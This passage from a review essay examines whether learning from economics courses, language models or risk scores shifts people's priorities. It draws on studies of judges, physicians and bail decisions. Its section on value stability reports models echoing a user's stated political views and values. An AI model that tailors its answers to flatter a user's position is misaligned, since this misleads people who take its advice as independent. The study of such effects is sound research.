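Y is the outcome, such as a vote. The "judge" term removes each judge's permanent tendencies, and the "court and year" term removes anything that affected the whole court that year. Courts assign most cases at random, so judges on the same court should get similar cases in a given year. The remaining coefficient, γ, is the average change after the course.

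The comparison would still be misleading if judges signed up just as their views were changing. Admitting judges in the order they applied reduced this risk, because there were more applicants than places from 1977 until the late 1980s and late applicants had to wait for another session. Republican appointees were slightly more likely to attend, but a judge's party did not predict the year of attendance.

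The researchers had about 200,000 decisions from the federal appeals courts between 1970 and 2005, and about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts between 1992 and 2003. The main estimates use only judges who attended the course, and cover roughly the first five or six years after it. To measure economic language, the researchers used a program that gives similar lists of numbers to words used in similar contexts. They then calculated how close each written opinion was to terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". The ranges in the last column are calculated from the study's standard errors.

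| Outcome | Change after the course | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +15.7 percentage points | 2.6 to 28.8 |
| Prison imposed, all crimes | +6.1 percentage points | 0.6 to 11.6 |
| Prison imposed, crimes other than drug offences | +8.0 percentage points | 1.6 to 14.5 |
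| Prison imposed, drug offences | +4.7 percentage points | −5.5 to 14.8 |

Prison sentences also became about 20% longer, although this estimate is less reliable. The change in language was larger before 1987, when the ideas were newer to judges, and it disappears when the analysis includes all later years. The change in votes remains, but the design measures long-term effects poorly because the comparison judges eventually took the course too.

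These effects are large for two weeks of teaching, but the intervals are wide. In several versions of the analysis, judges' votes on agencies were already changing in the three years before they attended. This trend disappears in other versions, but Ash and colleagues cannot fully rule out that some judges attended because they were becoming more conservative. The results for language and votes hold when each judge has equal weight in each year, but not when busier courts and years count for more. The result for prison sentences holds either way.

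The researchers estimate that the course could explain about 10% of the growth in conservative voting on the appeals courts from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. That estimate assumes an effect of five percentage points, but the standard error is seven, so the data are also consistent with the course having no effect.

### Whether the judges' values changed

The law and economics that the judges learned combined claims about the effects of legal rules with the principle that rules should promote *efficiency*, roughly the greatest total benefit from the resources used. A judge could change her decisions because she accepted the claims, the principle or both.

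One lecturer, Armen Alchian, told the judges he wanted to show them that "what you thought was bad really may not be". He asked them to imagine a capsule that would clean all the air in Los Angeles, and said he would refuse to use it because rents in poor neighbourhoods would rise by $20 a month. Whether rents would rise is a factual question, but values determine whether clean air is worth $20 a month to the people who live there and whether a judge should decide by that test. A judge who found the example convincing might not have distinguished the factual question from the value judgements.

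The sentencing results are just as hard to interpret. Economists who study crime often assume that people offend when the expected gain is greater than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a crime is worth $1,000 to the offender and the police catch one offender in five, the penalty must exceed $5,000 to deter it. A judge who had never thought about the chance of being caught could become harsher after learning this, without changing what she cared about. But American theories of punishment focused on retribution and rehabilitation until the late 1960s, and a judge who came to see deterrence as the main purpose of a sentence would have changed her priorities, even if her beliefs about offenders stayed the same.

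Learning economics could instead have made judges less willing to imprison people, by making them more aware of the burden on taxpayers, prisoners and their families. The estimated effect was smaller for drug offences, and Ash and colleagues connect this with lecturers such as Friedman, who thought drugs should be legal. If they are right, the judges absorbed a view about which acts deserve punishment. However, the estimates for drug offences and other crimes are too imprecise to show a real difference.

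Other results are mixed. The judges used more economic language but not more statistical language, which suggests that they took up a way of thinking more than a set of methods for checking facts. In a small sample of cases that experts had classified by hand, the judges' votes became more conservative on labour and regulation, with no clear change elsewhere. This makes a general political conversion unlikely, but could reflect either new beliefs about regulation or more concern about its costs. Ash and colleagues also cite Baye and Wright (2011), who found that parties were less likely to appeal against antitrust decisions by judges with economics training, which could be because those judges knew more about how markets work.

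One judge's account shows how closely learning a concept and changing one's values can be connected. Robert Carter, who called himself a social progressive and thought the economists' views on race were primitive, said he had learned that "social good comes at a price, a social and economic cost". He had never thought this through before, and afterwards he weighed the cost of a social good against the gain. He may have learned of costs he had overlooked, begun to give more weight to costs he already knew about, or both.

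To tell whether the course gave judges useful tools or persuaded them ideologically, the researchers would have needed to know what the judges believed about deterrence and the costs of regulation before and after the course. But they had only the judges' decisions. In a 2022 version of the paper, Ash and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out either explanation, and that the course may have done both.

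If some weights did change, the change was not obviously value drift. The judges applied for the course, knew its subject and often praised it. Two of them said it gave them "a principled basis for deciding close cases", which sounds like endorsement. But Henry Butler, a former director, regularly told judges at the end of the course that "there really should not be many different results" in their cases. The course also gave little attention to criminal law. A judge who sent more people to prison afterwards may not have known that she was doing so, or that the course had influenced her.

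Ash and colleagues argue that judges at the course would have dismissed obviously biased material, and that economics persuaded them because it was rigorous and its teachers had academic reputations to protect. An AI that estimates risks accurately could gain credibility in the same way. But the course also had famous lecturers, a beachside hotel and meals with colleagues, and the organisers kept in touch with judges for years. Some judges later joined conservative legal networks. The study cannot show how much of the effect came from the concepts alone, the part an AI would be most likely to reproduce.

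### Economics students

Researchers have argued for decades about whether economics changes students' values. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Economics students betrayed their partners about 60% of the time, compared with about 39% for other students. This difference could have existed before university, since economics may appeal more to people who expect others to be selfish. The researchers therefore asked students at the start and end of a term about situations such as finding a lost envelope of cash. Answers shifted more towards cynicism in a microeconomics class that emphasised self-interest than in an astronomy class, but the students were only predicting behaviour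 and had not been assigned to classes at random.

Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2021) studied students before and after four different intermediate microeconomics courses and compared them with students who were not taking one. They measured generosity in experiments and also asked for opinions. None of the courses had a discernible effect on students' self-interest or on how selfish they thought other people were, and the courses had little effect on political views. This suggests that much of the gap between economists and other people comes from who chooses to study economics.

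Some studies do find that teaching affects how people behave or what they support. Ash and colleagues cite two. In a working paper by Fisman and colleagues (2009), law students taught by a professor with economics training behaved less generously in experiments one and three years later. Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) found that even a brief economics lesson changed how people behaved in games about contributing to a common fund. The effects don't always go in the same direction. Stantcheva (2021) found that a short video on the trade-off between redistribution and efficiency increased support for progressive taxes. The content of a lesson may matter more than the fact that it is about economics.

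Girardi and colleagues found no effect, but their study does not contradict the results for judges. Most of the student experiments measured selfishness, usually by asking people to divide money between themselves and someone else. The judges decided what should happen to other people, and gained nothing directly from ruling against an agency or imposing a prison sentence. A judge could start giving efficiency more weight in court and remain just as generous with her own money.

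## What values AI systems show in medicine, law and policy

The economics course was probably most able to change judges' priorities where it kept returning to one consideration, efficiency. An AI teacher could have a similar effect if its advice favours some considerations over others consistently enough for a learner to pick up the pattern. Researchers have looked for such patterns in medicine, law and public policy, mostly by giving language models hard cases and recording their choices. These studies examine the models, not the people who learn from them, so they can show only whether there is a pattern for learners to absorb.

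### Why choices reveal more than stated values

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude's values by collecting the ones it expressed in conversation. The researchers ran automated classifiers over about 308,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, all of which called for more than a factual answer, and identified 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. The most common were those one would expect of an assistant, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency.

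Few people would mind a learner absorbing these values, but a list of values does not show how much weight each one gets. Two doctors can both believe in honesty and kindness and still disagree about how much to tell a frightened patient, because they differ on which should take priority when the two conflict.

Models' accounts of their own priorities can also be unreliable. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models made choices that conflicted with the values they claimed to hold. Doctors do this too. The researchers therefore inferred models' values from their decisions rather than their statements, using a benchmark and method they call VALUEPRISM.

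The benchmark consists of 50 medical dilemmas, each with two options that a reasonable doctor might choose. In one, the doctor can send a psychiatric patient home or keep them in hospital against their will. A language model drafted the cases, a physician edited them, and a second physician independently approved them. Each option has labels, hidden from the models being tested, that show how it relates to four principles common in medical ethics: *autonomy* (letting patients decide for themselves), *beneficence* (doing what is best for the patient), *nonmaleficence* (avoiding harm that a doctor could foresee) and *justice* (balancing the good of the patient against the good of others).

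An option scores +1 for a principle it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. For each principle, Δ is the first option's score minus the second's. If p is the share of the time that a decision-maker picks the first option, the method looks for the four weights w that best fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

across all the cases. Suppose the first option promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, and the second does the reverse. Then Δ_A is 2 and Δ_N is −2. A doctor with a weight of 0.8 on autonomy and 0.3 on nonmaleficence would have log-odds of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and would choose the first option about 73% of the time. One such case says little about the weights, but 50 cases that set different principles against each other can separate them.

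A last step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of v = exp(w_v / 0.262) / (the same expression added up over all four principles).

This step magnifies differences between weights. Weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become shares of about 64%, 20%, 9% and 6%, so the largest weight is four times the smallest, but its share is about ten times as large. A 6% share for autonomy does not mean that the model sides with the patient in only 6% of cases.

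### How models compare with physicians

Chandak and colleagues tested 12 models and compared them with a panel of physicians who answered the same cases. Eight models were no further from the physicians' pooled profile than most individual physicians were. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) each gave autonomy a share of between 6.1% and 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians. A junior doctor who learned from one of these four when to override a patient's wishes would be learning from a model that most of the panel would consider too ready to do so.

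The paper's title and emphasis changed between versions. In an earlier version, the researchers concluded that most models "achieve value calibration" and named only three outliers. In the latest, they focus on VALUEPRISM as a measurement tool, add Kimi K2 to the outliers and claim only that most models fall within the panel's range. The panel was a convenience sample of American physicians, mainly from academic medical centres, who may care more about autonomy than doctors elsewhere.

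The results also depend on how the options are labelled. When physicians relabelled the options without seeing the original labels, the models closest to the panel and furthest from it stayed largely the same, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle and only two kept the same order for all four principles. The finding that GPT-5.2 differs from these physicians is therefore fairly secure, but a claim that a particular model puts justice first is not.

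Relabelling also cannot fix the method's assumption that every difference in choices reflects a difference in how values are weighted. Models and physicians may disagree about the facts. A model that rated the psychiatric patient as very likely to attempt suicide could recommend keeping them in hospital even if it gave autonomy as much weight as the physicians did. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed each model's estimate of the risk. Yamin and colleagues collected such estimates in their study of emergency referrals.

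The models differed from physicians most in consistency. In the earlier version, which had a panel of 20 physicians, the median case split them 70 to 30. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and they were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. In their written explanations, which were more balanced, the models usually mentioned principles on both sides before recommending one option. A student who read only the explanations might think the model was undecided, even though it would have recommended the same option for almost every similar patient.

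Priorities varied about as much from model to model as from physician to physician, but a hospital would probably buy only one model. Junior doctors normally train under several senior colleagues who disagree, which gives them a chance to notice that a decision depends on values. If most of their lessons came from one model, they would see less of this disagreement, even if the model's priorities were reasonable.

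### Patients' wishes and scarce treatments

How a model weighs values by default would matter less if it followed a patient's stated preferences instead. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this by asking four models to recommend a treatment in a cancer case and a cardiology case, and to rate how aggressive the treatment was from 1 to 5. The cases included one of 12 patient statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or, in a control version, no stated preference.

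| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

Every model acknowledged the patient's wishes every time, yet the recommendations moved by about one point or less. Statements about risk had the most effect, and statements about who should decide had the least. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering did not help. Basu describes the changes as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but they are 13% to 27% according to the study's own index.

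Even the higher figures are hard to judge, because nobody knows how far the recommendations should have moved. A patient who dislikes side effects may still need the standard treatment, and a full four-point change would often be bad medicine. The study was also a small pilot, and the models rated their own aggressiveness. The last column is its best evidence of a problem, because a change in the wrong direction is hard to defend. Basu wanted to supply data for labels that would tell doctors a model's default values.

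In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 rare-disease cases about treatments that are scarce or extremely expensive. Each case had two defensible options that served different principles. All the models chose justice more often than any other principle, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was available. When they chose justice, they mostly favoured sharing resources equally, and less often giving priority to the sickest patients or to those who had been disadvantaged.

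A learner could easily mistake this kind of priority for expertise, because "fair allocation" sounds like a single skill even though equal shares and priority for the sickest can send a drug to different patients. Treatment for a child with a rare and rapidly fatal disease may cost two million dollars, so giving that child only an equal claim on the budget can mean no treatment. The study compares the models with each other and not with doctors, so it does not show that human committees would choose differently.

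GPT models also had 5.7 times the odds of choosing autonomy when the decision belonged to an individual instead of a committee. Zhao and colleagues call this an "authority bias", but they did not test the same case with different decision-makers. They sorted finished cases by who was deciding, and almost all the cases with a justice option involved committees. Since the models usually chose justice over autonomy, they would have chosen autonomy less often in committee cases even if the decision-maker had no effect on their choices.

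### Precedent and sympathy in court

Law offers a cleaner comparison because researchers have given the same case to human judges and a language model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used a language model to repeat an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for 31 US federal judges. The judges and the model decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the file made the defendant look sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, producing four versions. Comparing decisions across the versions shows how much each factor affected them.

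The judges responded to sympathy and paid less attention to precedent. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did the opposite, as had law students in the same experiment. The difference was hard to remove through prompting. Posner and Saran (2025) asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they had Claude write and then edited, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

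A law clerk who learned to analyse appeals from this model would probably learn to give precedent a lot of weight and the defendant's character almost none. Whether that would be a loss depends on one's values. Posner and Saran suspect that experienced judges depart from the rules for good reasons, such as avoiding an unjust result. Someone who cares more about predictability could call the same departures favouritism. The experiment had only about eight judges for each version of the case, so it gives only a rough idea of how judges in general would respond.

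The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a 2026 lecture in which Posner offered an explanation for the model's behaviour. Models learn from published opinions, in which judges justify their decisions by citing rules. Sympathy may influence a decision without appearing in the opinion. A model would therefore learn what Posner calls the "official story" of law, and would pass on the weight judges claim to give rules and sympathy instead of the weight they actually give them. Posner also reports a second experiment, on which state's or country's law should apply to a dispute. AI models again followed the rules consistently, while human judges varied and sometimes made mistakes.

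Other evidence suggests that models are not strict about rules in every legal task. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models were less prone than people to the *halo effect*, the tendency to let one attractive quality influence judgments of a person's other qualities. But they showed a stronger *virtuous victim effect*, the tendency to see people as morally better because someone has wronged them. A model's judgments could therefore favour sympathetic victims but not sympathetic defendants. A learner who absorbed both habits would become harsher while believing she had only become more objective.

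Models also tend to agree with each other more than judges do. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. This is fairer to defendants if the typical sentence is right, but it would give people learning from the models fewer signs that a different sentence was possible.

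Models may have little distinctive to teach about many everyday legal judgments. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts use in many areas of law. The models generally tracked people's answers well, but a few questions produced large gaps. On one about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairwise comparisons. A gap like this could matter to a judge who mainly hears immigration cases, even if models and people agree well on average.

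### A preference for existing policies

Chatbots favour the status quo, according to *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*. The University of Waterloo announced the finding in October 2026 in *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*. The researchers asked models about cars, recipes, home heating and public policy, but only the policy questions formed a controlled experiment.

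In one of these questions, from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The full experiment had 24 scenarios like this one. The researchers presented each as a new plan and as an existing one, with the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100. This made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots supported existing plans about 70% of the time and new plans about 34% of the time. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so a learner could not easily avoid the pattern by switching chatbots.

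The models consistently preferred to leave things as they were. Their answers about the turbines depended on which policy came first, which should not have happened if they were only weighing birds against emissions. A staffer who learned policy analysis from these chatbots might pick up the habit of demanding more evidence for a new policy than for an old one, and apply it to subjects the chatbots never taught her.

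Some of this preference may be reasonable. An existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny, and repealing it can be disruptive and expensive. If the chatbots' answers took this into account, they partly reflected beliefs about the facts. A staffer who learned from them that change is often expensive would show an information effect. The experiment does not distinguish answers based on such beliefs from a simple bias against change. The researchers also found no strong sign of the bias in answers about recipes or home heating, so it may not extend to all advice.

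Models also seem to share priorities for public spending. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide social budgets in Spain and Germany. All four divided them in a similar way in both countries, which the paper attributes to housing and youth unemployment being more prominent in public debate than pensions and routine healthcare. Because the Chinese model's choices resembled those of the American ones, the paper infers that the bias comes from training data and not from how companies later refine their models. That is plausible, but companies also refine their models in similar ways, which could produce a shared pattern too.

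If the explanation is right, a civil servant who learned budgeting from any of these models could come to treat the most discussed problems as the most important ones. That priority would be harder to notice or correct because no developer chose it.

### Whether these values are stable enough to learn

The evidence so far could overstate how much a model can pass on to learners. If its priorities change with the wording of a question or the role it is playing, they may not form a stable objective, and a learner would find no consistent pattern in them even after seeing many examples.

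According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models facing moral dilemmas favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people's answers, the models' answers also depended on whether the wording called for a "yes" or a "no". *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) examines how high-stakes advice can change when the same odds are described as a chance of gain or a chance of loss. In tests on diabetes, Liu and colleagues told models how much worse one error was than another, but the models usually failed to adjust.

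The values that models express also vary with the role they are given and the views of the user. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave models the profiles of different jurors and found that the models' verdicts followed the ideology or personal affinities in the profile. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that models' answers about the environment shifted with the persona they were playing and moved towards the user's stated political position. In *Values in the Wild*, Claude often repeated a user's values when it supported the user's request, and expressed different values in different kinds of conversation.

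Chandak and colleagues tested the objection for medical dilemmas by rewording the sentences that carried each case's ethical content, changing between 20% and 100% of the words but keeping the meaning. Three leading models changed their recommendations less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when they answered the original case again. When the researchers reversed the values at stake, the rate rose to 23%. The models also stayed consistent when they weren't told to choose, and still recommended one of the two options in about 99% of their answers. In these cases at least, the models responded more to the ethical content than to the phrasing.

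A model's answers can also change according to a consistent rule. The chatbots in the Waterloo study changed their answers about the turbines predictably, and a learner could pick up the rule behind the changes. Similarly, a doctor might learn from a model to stress fairness on a committee and the patient's wishes at the bedside. Many doctors already do this and would defend it, so a change of emphasis between roles does not show that someone has no values.

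How much the instability matters probably depends on how people use the model. A hospital's training tool would usually give the model the same instructions every day and describe patients in a standard format. Even if different wording would have produced different priorities, the junior doctors using the tool would not see them. They would see hundreds of cases decided with one set of priorities, much like the doctors who trained with the 5% system.

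A doctor who types her own questions into a chatbot, by contrast, may influence its answers. If she is wary of treatment, she may dwell on the side effects when she describes a patient, and the chatbot may give a more cautious answer. She would be unlikely to pick up a new threshold for treatment this way, but she might become more confident in her existing one, because answers that seemed independent kept matching her view.

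## Decision aids and automation bias

A doctor can act on an AI's priorities for years by accepting its recommendations, without ever learning those priorities. Most research on decision aids concerns this kind of reliance. A few studies either separate what people believe about a case from how they weigh the considerations in it, or remove the aid to see whether its influence persists.

### Why people accept wrong advice

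According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in medicine. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the work of Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who explained the bias as a problem of attention. Checking a machine's advice takes attention that people need for other tasks, so they are most likely to skip the check when they have a lot to think about.

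People may also skip checking an aid's advice because checks rarely find an error. Suppose an aid is right in 95 of 100 cases and a proper check takes five minutes. A doctor who checks every case spends 500 minutes to find five errors, or 100 minutes for each. If a new version is right in 99 cases, the same work finds only one error. The doctor then has good reason to check less, but will miss more of the errors that remain.

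People also defer more when advice is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This matters for value weights, such as how many unnecessary biopsies one early diagnosis is worth, because no test can verify them the way a biopsy can verify a cancer diagnosis.

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes,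 so these figures don't measure how often bad advice would harm patients.

### Trials of language-model advice

Advice from language models often helps doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, by Goh and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, by the same group (2025), doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, by Everett and colleagues (2026), AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

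Other trials have measured the effect of wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave six fictitious cases to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. They randomly assigned some doctors to receive accurate suggestions from ChatGPT and others to receive suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted. The doctors could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and about 70% did. The group that received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician.

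Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied when doctors accept such errors. Their 46 participants, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

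In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap. Still, the doctors did not accept all of the model's answers. They changed their own mainly when they thought they had seen evidence for the model's, as a careful person would.

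Automation bias seems to do less damage when the AI is very accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist adopted its error and was less accurate as a result. In another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors saw reports from a chatbot before meeting real patients. The researchers could not distinguish these doctors' notes from those of other doctors, and found no significant differences in the tests they ordered or the treatments they planned. This comparison could miss a small change in a treatment threshold, but it is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale.

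None of these trials shows a change in values. A radiologist who accepts the wrong rating for a mammogram has a false belief about the mammogram, but may care as much as before about missed cancers and false alarms. The trials also measured performance while the advice was available. To find a weight effect, researchers need to know what people believed about each case as well as what they decided.

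### Separating beliefs from weights

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,140 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. 1,040 of them worked on bail cases, where the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again must be weighed against the defendant's liberty. The other 1,100 worked on applications for government home-improvement loans, where the risk of default competes with the aim of helping people on low incomes.

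For each setting, the researchers trained a program on more than 45,000 past cases to predict the risk. Half the participants saw its prediction, a figure from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The program did not recommend a decision.

The researchers also needed to know how risky people thought each defendant or applicant was. But asking the decision-makers would have drawn their attention to risk, and the researchers were testing whether the score had that same effect.

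Green and Chen's solution was to use different people. A quarter of the participants estimated the risk for 40 defendants or applicants each, and the rest made decisions about 30 each. Both groups included people who saw the score and people who did not. For every defendant, the researchers averaged the estimates of those who had seen the score and treated the result as the *perceived risk* for decision-makers who had also seen it. They did the same for people who had not seen the score. They then fitted this equation, leaving aside terms for differences between participants, cases and the order of the cases:

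log-odds of detention or rejection = a + b × risk + c × score + d × risk × score.

*Risk* is perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and *score* is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for everyone else. If the score changed only people's estimates, *c* and *d* would both be zero. Two defendants with a perceived risk of 30% would then be equally likely to be detained, whether or not people had seen a score. If *c* or *d* is not zero, people made different decisions at the same perceived risk, as they would if the score had changed their weights.

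In the bail setting, a was −2.74, b was 0.60, c was −1.14 and d was 0.27. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, the log-odds without a score are −2.74 + 3 × 0.60 = −0.94, which is a 28% chance of detention. With a score, the log-odds are −3.88 + 3 × 0.87 = −1.27, which is a 22% chance. The table also covers a riskier defendant and a loan applicant.

| Decision | Perceived risk | Chance without the score | Chance with the score |
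|---|---|---|---|
| Detain the defendant | 30% | 28% | 22% |
| Detain the defendant | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Reject the loan | 30% | 9% | 19% |

In bail cases, the score made people more lenient towards defendants who seemed safe and harsher towards those who seemed dangerous. In loan cases, it made them more cautious at every level of risk and roughly doubled the odds of rejection.

The researchers then simulated decisions about more than 4,000 defendants and applicants to see how much these shifts mattered. If the score had changed only people's estimates, the detention rate for Black defendants would have been 5.6 percentage points higher than the rate for white defendants. The shift in decisions widened this gap to 7.5 points, even though it reduced detention for both groups, by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants. Participants thought Black defendants were riskier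 on average, so fewer of them benefited from the greater leniency towards low-risk defendants.

For loans, the simulated rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 23.2% when participants saw a score. Better estimates alone would have cut it to 14.9%, because participants without a score had greatly overestimated the risk. Green and Chen attribute the 8.3-point difference to greater caution, which cancelled out the benefit of better information.

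Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not, and the two groups said similar things about which considerations should take priority. In this respect they resembled the doctor who treats at 5% while still stating a ratio of four to one. But the researchers did not retest the same people without the score, so the experiment cannot show whether the change would have lasted long enough to count as value drift.

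### How secure the result is

The analysis assumes that decision-makers saw the same risks as the people who made the estimates, but they may not have. The people making estimates had good reason to rely on the score, because they gave their answers on the same scale and could earn a bonus for accuracy, an incentive the decision-makers didn't have.

The problem is most serious for loans. The score lowered the average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate hardly changed, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. Rejections would also have stayed the same if decision-makers had ignored the score completely. The analysis would still have found a large weight effect, because it would have assumed that they used the lower estimates and attributed the unchanged rejection rate to a change in weight.

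Decision-makers gave the score some weight, since applicants whose estimated risk fell further tended to have better results. But they may have believed high scores and dismissed low ones, which would also have kept rejections up. That would be a selective change in beliefs rather than a change in priorities.

The bail result has a different weakness. The level of perceived risk at which detention became more likely than not hardly moved, from about 46% to 45%. Decisions followed the average estimate more closely when people saw a score, but perhaps only because people agreed more about the risk. Suppose two people without a score put a defendant's risk at 20% and 60%. Their average is 40%, but they might make opposite decisions. If a score leads both to say 40%, their decisions will fit the average better, even though neither has changed priorities. Green and Chen report that their data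 rule out a related explanation, that the score only made people more confident in their estimates.

The experiment is still the most direct evidence that a machine's output can change how people weigh a risk, and it is more persuasive than a comparison of decisions alone. The evidence would be stronger if a later study measured the decision-makers' own beliefs, perhaps after their last decision.

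Another limitation is that the participants had no legal training, no responsibility for the outcome and less than a minute for most decisions. Someone who has never thought about bail may have no settled priorities, and so could easily adopt one from a number on the screen. A judge has heard thousands of cases and works under rules about what to consider. Green and Chen reply that framing also affects judges and financial professionals, and sometimes affects financial professionals more than laypeople. They also cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. However, the experiment did not measure perceived risk, so the judges may only have changed their estimates of risk.

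### What professionals do with risk scores

Professionals often give risk scores little weight. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants before a bail decision. Giving the judge the scores made little overall difference to the decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) examines another randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah. It evaluates the decisions under several assumptions about how good or bad each outcome would be, because no single standard can settle whether a bail decision was right.

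Judges sometimes depart from a risk score because it conflicts with their values. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the use of these scores in Virginia sentencing. At first, judges gave longer sentences to people who scored high and shorter ones to people who scored low, but they seemed to use the scores less over time. They also remained lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as likely to reoffend. The scores measured only risk, while courts have traditionally also treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people seem less blameworthy.

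Judges may also use a risk score to justify what they already want to do. Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. The judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions that eased other pressures on them, such as heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A court's records could then show high scores followed by detention even if the scores hadn't changed any judge's decision.

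Child-welfare caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, relied on their own judgment even more. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams decided whether to investigate 207 reports of abuse or neglect. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, but they had to discuss the report first.

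When the score matched the caseworkers' own judgment, they took it as confirmation and moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." When the score differed from their judgment, they usually explained it away, arguing, for example, that the tool relied too much on a family's history or did not take into account that a social worker was already visiting. Their decisions were not significantly associated with the scores, and Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a score had changed.

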